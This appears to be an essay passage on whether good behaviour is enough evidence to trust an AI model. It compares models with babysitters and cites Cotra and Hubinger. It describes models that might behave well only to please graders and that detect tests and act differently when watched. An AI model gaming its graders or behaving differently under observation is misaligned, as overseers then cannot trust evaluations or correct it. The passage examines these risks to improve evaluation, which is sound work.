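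In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, thinks the field is not ready for anyone to certify models as safe. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra wants independent investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work. One difficulty with this proposal is that published test materials may end up in the next model's training data. Investigators can reduce this risk by releasing results and methods but withholding the exact scenarios.

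### Judging people by what they do

Parents rely on references, a trial evening and how the children seem afterwards to judge a babysitter, and over the years they come to trust someone whose motives they have never confirmed. If good behaviour in enough varied situations is sufficient for trusting people, it seems unfair to ask for more from a model, especially one with millions of recorded conversations. The philosophers who defended opaque medical programs similarly argued that we trust radiologists without inspecting their brains.

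Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection over what an average human would want, but calls it a close decision.

The comparison with people leaves out what parents already know about babysitters. Other people have similar bodies, needs and upbringings, so most of the strange explanations for their kindness are very unlikely from the start. In Bayesian terms, the parents have a strong prior that the babysitter is trustworthy, so they need little evidence from behaviour. Nobody knows what the prior should be for a new kind of model. Højmark and colleagues give a specific reason to worry that a model might behave well just to please its grader, because models, unlike most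 babysitters, are trained through repeated scoring that rewards whatever pleases the grader.

Parents also learn how a babysitter behaves when not expecting to be checked, for example by coming home early. A model that suspected it was being tested in 96 per cent of cases would offer few such chances. A babysitter can also do only limited damage in one evening, while copies of one model may be working for thousands of companies at the same time. Even with people, we don't rely on character alone when a lot is at stake, and banks audit employees they trust.

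In other respects, researchers can learn more about a model than anyone can about a person. They can put it in the same situation 1,000 times, change one detail, and compare two copies with opposite beliefs about who is watching. "Varied situations" would have to mean situations that separate one motive from another, such as a task where the grader rewards a broken promise. A million ordinary conversations would add very little evidence about the model's motives if honesty also earned approval in all of them.
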